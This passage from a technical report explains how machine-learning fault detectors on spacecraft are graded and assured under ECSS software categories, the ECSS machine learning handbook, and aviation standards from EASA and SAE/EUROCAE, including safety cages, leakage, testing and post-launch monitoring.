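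If a detector only reports, a false alarm wastes some of the operators' time, and a missed fault leaves the spacecraft as well protected as it was without the detector. Because the worst consequence is minor, the software is category D, even if the classical layer is not counted as a provision.

This holds only while the mission does not depend on the detector's reports. If engineers widen an antenna's temperature limits because the detector watches for overheating, a missed fault could lead to the loss of the antenna. If that loss would seriously degrade the mission, the function moves up to category III and the software to category C. The classical layer could not bring the software back to category D, because the widened limits no longer cover the fault.

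If the detector can switch to a backup unit, a needless switch-over matters as much as a missed one, because under ECSS standards a function that runs when it should not has failed. For example, if a switch-over during a probe's orbit-insertion burn would interrupt the burn and lose the mission, the function is in criticality category II, and its software is in category B unless a compensating provision exists.

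The classical layer cannot cancel a false alarm, so it is not a provision against this failure. It could be a provision against missed faults that cross a limit, but the detector would stay at B because the worst consequence sets the grade.

Other provisions could lower the detector to category C. An operational procedure could have operators disable its Service 19 entry before the burn, or a conventional category B program could block the switch-over whenever the engine is running. To reach category D, engineers would have to limit the detector to actions that could cause nothing worse than a major degradation, and provide a safeguard for those actions too.

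These grades also require that the detector cannot disturb more critical software. If one program can make a more critical one fail, by passing on a failure or through shared resources, ECSS puts both in the higher category. In the CubeSat program that runs its rules and random forest on one core, the forest would probably have to meet the same grade as the rules. ADAP's separate processor makes a lower grade much easier to defend.

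### What the machine learning handbook asks

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) acknowledges that the existing software quality requirements suit deterministic algorithms, not learning systems. The handbook covers categories B, C and D, but not A. Its recommendations are not binding, and each project still has to define its own rules for machine learning.

Its advice on data begins with the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model will operate. It advises developers to compare their data with that range, including the worst cases. For Hera's wheel detector, this comparison would have shown the gap between the cruise data and operations near the asteroid.

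Developers should then split the data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, tune it on the validation set and use the test set only once, to evaluate the chosen model. The handbook also warns against leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Leakage can easily happen with telemetry. If developers cut a record into overlapping windows and shuffle them before the split, nearly identical windows end up in both the training and test sets.

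ECSS advises against putting augmented data, meaning synthetic data made from real data, in the test set. This advice is hard to follow when testing fault detectors, because a test set from a healthy spacecraft contains no faults, and without faults engineers can't measure recall. They therefore often add invented faults to healthy telemetry, as Airbus did for ADAP's damaged solar array. ECSS does accept in its handbook that space projects often have to rely on simulated and synthetic data, so a project would have to justify the exception and show that the invented faults resemble real ones.

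The handbook's rule of thumb for scores is also awkward. It uses F1, the Astrone KI team's F score with β set to 1, which weights precision and recall equally. Under this rule, an F1 above 0.9 is very good, and developers should discard a model that scores below 0.8. ADAP's original attitude-sensor detector would just pass with 0.81. The reduced forecasting model that Goetze and colleagues built for ESA telemetry would fail with 0.76, although its very low false-alarm rate may make it the better choice to layer over a working classical system. ECSS adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application.

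For training, the handbook recommends starting with the simplest model that could work, including methods without machine learning, and recording every step that led to the final choice. Training is partly random, so the same data and procedure can produce different models. A project therefore has to qualify one particular set of weights, and a retrained detector needs new tests.

The robustness tests cover noisy inputs, inputs unlike the training data and flipped bits in the weights. Developers can also measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the test inputs activate. This is a rough substitute for branch coverage, but a test set can activate every unit without containing a realistic fault. Developers can formally prove some properties, such as that small changes in the input do not change the result. ECSS describes these proofs as a subject of ongoing research and as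 difficult for all but the simplest networks.

Another recommended test is to score the model separately on an important group of cases. This would have helped with several detectors in this field. Faults that stay inside the limits are an obvious group to choose, since the fallback may miss them too. For Astrone KI, such a score would have shown how much the network added to ordinary limit checks.

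If engineers shrink or quantize the model, they should repeat the evaluation and tests, first on the development computer and then on the flight hardware. ADAP's losses on its accelerators show why both are necessary.

### The safety cage

For failures that testing cannot rule out, the handbook recommends a safety cage, which is a set of conventional rules and backups around the model that act before the system reaches a catastrophic state. Engineers first list how the model could fail: it may not run, may give a wrong result, or may give a result at the wrong time. They then trace the effects of each failure through the spacecraft and choose a safeguard.

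ECSS warns, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second learned model may fail for the same reasons as the first. The safeguards around the model, called the cage, should be conventional software, hardware or a person. For category B, the model and the cage should share as little hardware as possible, and a failure of the model should not spread to the cage. For anomaly detection, ECSS recommends running the model and the cage synchronously by default.

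In one of the handbook's examples, a learned model estimates the distance to another spacecraft during a rendezvous. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity, calculates the limits within which the distance should lie. If the learned estimate falls outside these limits, the software alerts the classical FDIR, which can ignore the model or move the spacecraft away.

The example does not transfer directly to a fault detector, because conventional software often has no comparable way to check an alarm. When a detector has authority over recoveries, the useful parts of the cage are the rules that block or limit the detector's actions.

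### Monitoring after launch

A detector that passes every test can still get worse in orbit as sensors age or the mission changes. ECSS therefore recommends planning early which data the spacecraft will record about the model, such as the distribution of its inputs and the number of invalid outputs. Room for these records is limited, so engineers must choose the most informative ones.

The handbook also recommends retraining on the ground rather than on board, and uploading new weights securely. A new model can first run in a shadow deployment, the side-by-side arrangement that DLR plans for its ground software. A canary deployment instead starts the new model on a small share of cases. This is risky for a detector that can switch hardware, since one false alarm may use up a spare.

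These recommendations may become requirements. A document chart from ECSS (2025) includes ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, a standard on machine learning software engineering, verification and validation, which appears to be new and still in preparation. ESA has also funded a project to extend the handbook, with anomaly detection in satellite telemetry as one of three test cases.

### Aviation's rules

The ECSS handbook borrows many of its terms from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), although aviation rules do not apply to spacecraft. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at two levels: AI that assists people (Level 1) and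 AI that works together with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

A detector that sends reports to operators would fit Level 1. One that switches units while a probe is out of contact would probably belong to Level 3, which covers more autonomous systems and lies outside the first proposal. Aviation therefore offers the least guidance for this second use, which needs assurance most.

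In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared domain, including robustness tests, performance monitoring and controls on data quality. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* outlines EASA's earlier guidance, with a separate heading for reducing AI safety risks. A conventional monitor or backup would fit under that heading, but it is unclear how much it would reduce the evidence EASA requires about the model.

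The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft to comments in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gives June 2026 as the target publication date, though it is uncertain whether the committee met that date. Supporting information was due a year later, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

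ARP6983/ED-324 covers the development and assurance of the learned component, while ASTM's F3269 leaves that component unassured and relies on the monitor and backup instead. It is unclear whether ARP6983/ED-324 would give a developer credit for a conventional backup, as ECSS's grades do. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report from June 2026, describes broader uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

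### The other 90% of the system

Harwot estimates that the AI makes up about 10% of Huld's detection system for Hera. Existing ECSS standards apply to the rest, which is ordinary code and programmable logic that prepares the inputs, runs the model and checks its outputs. Much of the work of qualifying a detector is therefore familiar to space engineers.

They can also check that the model still behaves like the prototype after they move it to the flight computer. An exact match is usually impossible, since even two versions of the same machine-learning software give slightly different results. In Huld's tests, quantization to 8-bit integers changed the model's predictions by 4.35% on average. Engineers therefore must set a tolerance and compare the alarms as well as the scores, because a small change can move a window's score across the alarm threshold. They can do this without real faults,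 and it would reveal a problem like the one that raised false alarms in ADAP's antenna detector.

The evidence is weaker for claims about what the detector will do in orbit:

| Claim | What can support it |
|---|---|
| The detector meets its time and memory limits | Measurements on the flight processor |
| The flight version matches the prototype | The same telemetry run through both |
| Limit checks continue if the detector halts | Ordinary tests and an analysis of shared resources |
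| The detector can start only permitted recoveries | Ordinary tests of the monitoring tables and blocking rules |
| False alarms are rare | Long records of healthy telemetry from similar conditions |
| The detector finds an artificial fault of a stated size | Faults injected into telemetry |
| The detector finds real faults | Records of real faults, which few missions have |

Hera's data contained no real faults, so tests on it could not support the last claim. A contract can still include a requirement that engineers can verify, such as that the detector must flag a rise of 0.1 amperes in a wheel's current within six hours in 95% of injected cases. But engineers cannot verify in the same way that the detector recognises a worn bearing unless they have telemetry from one.
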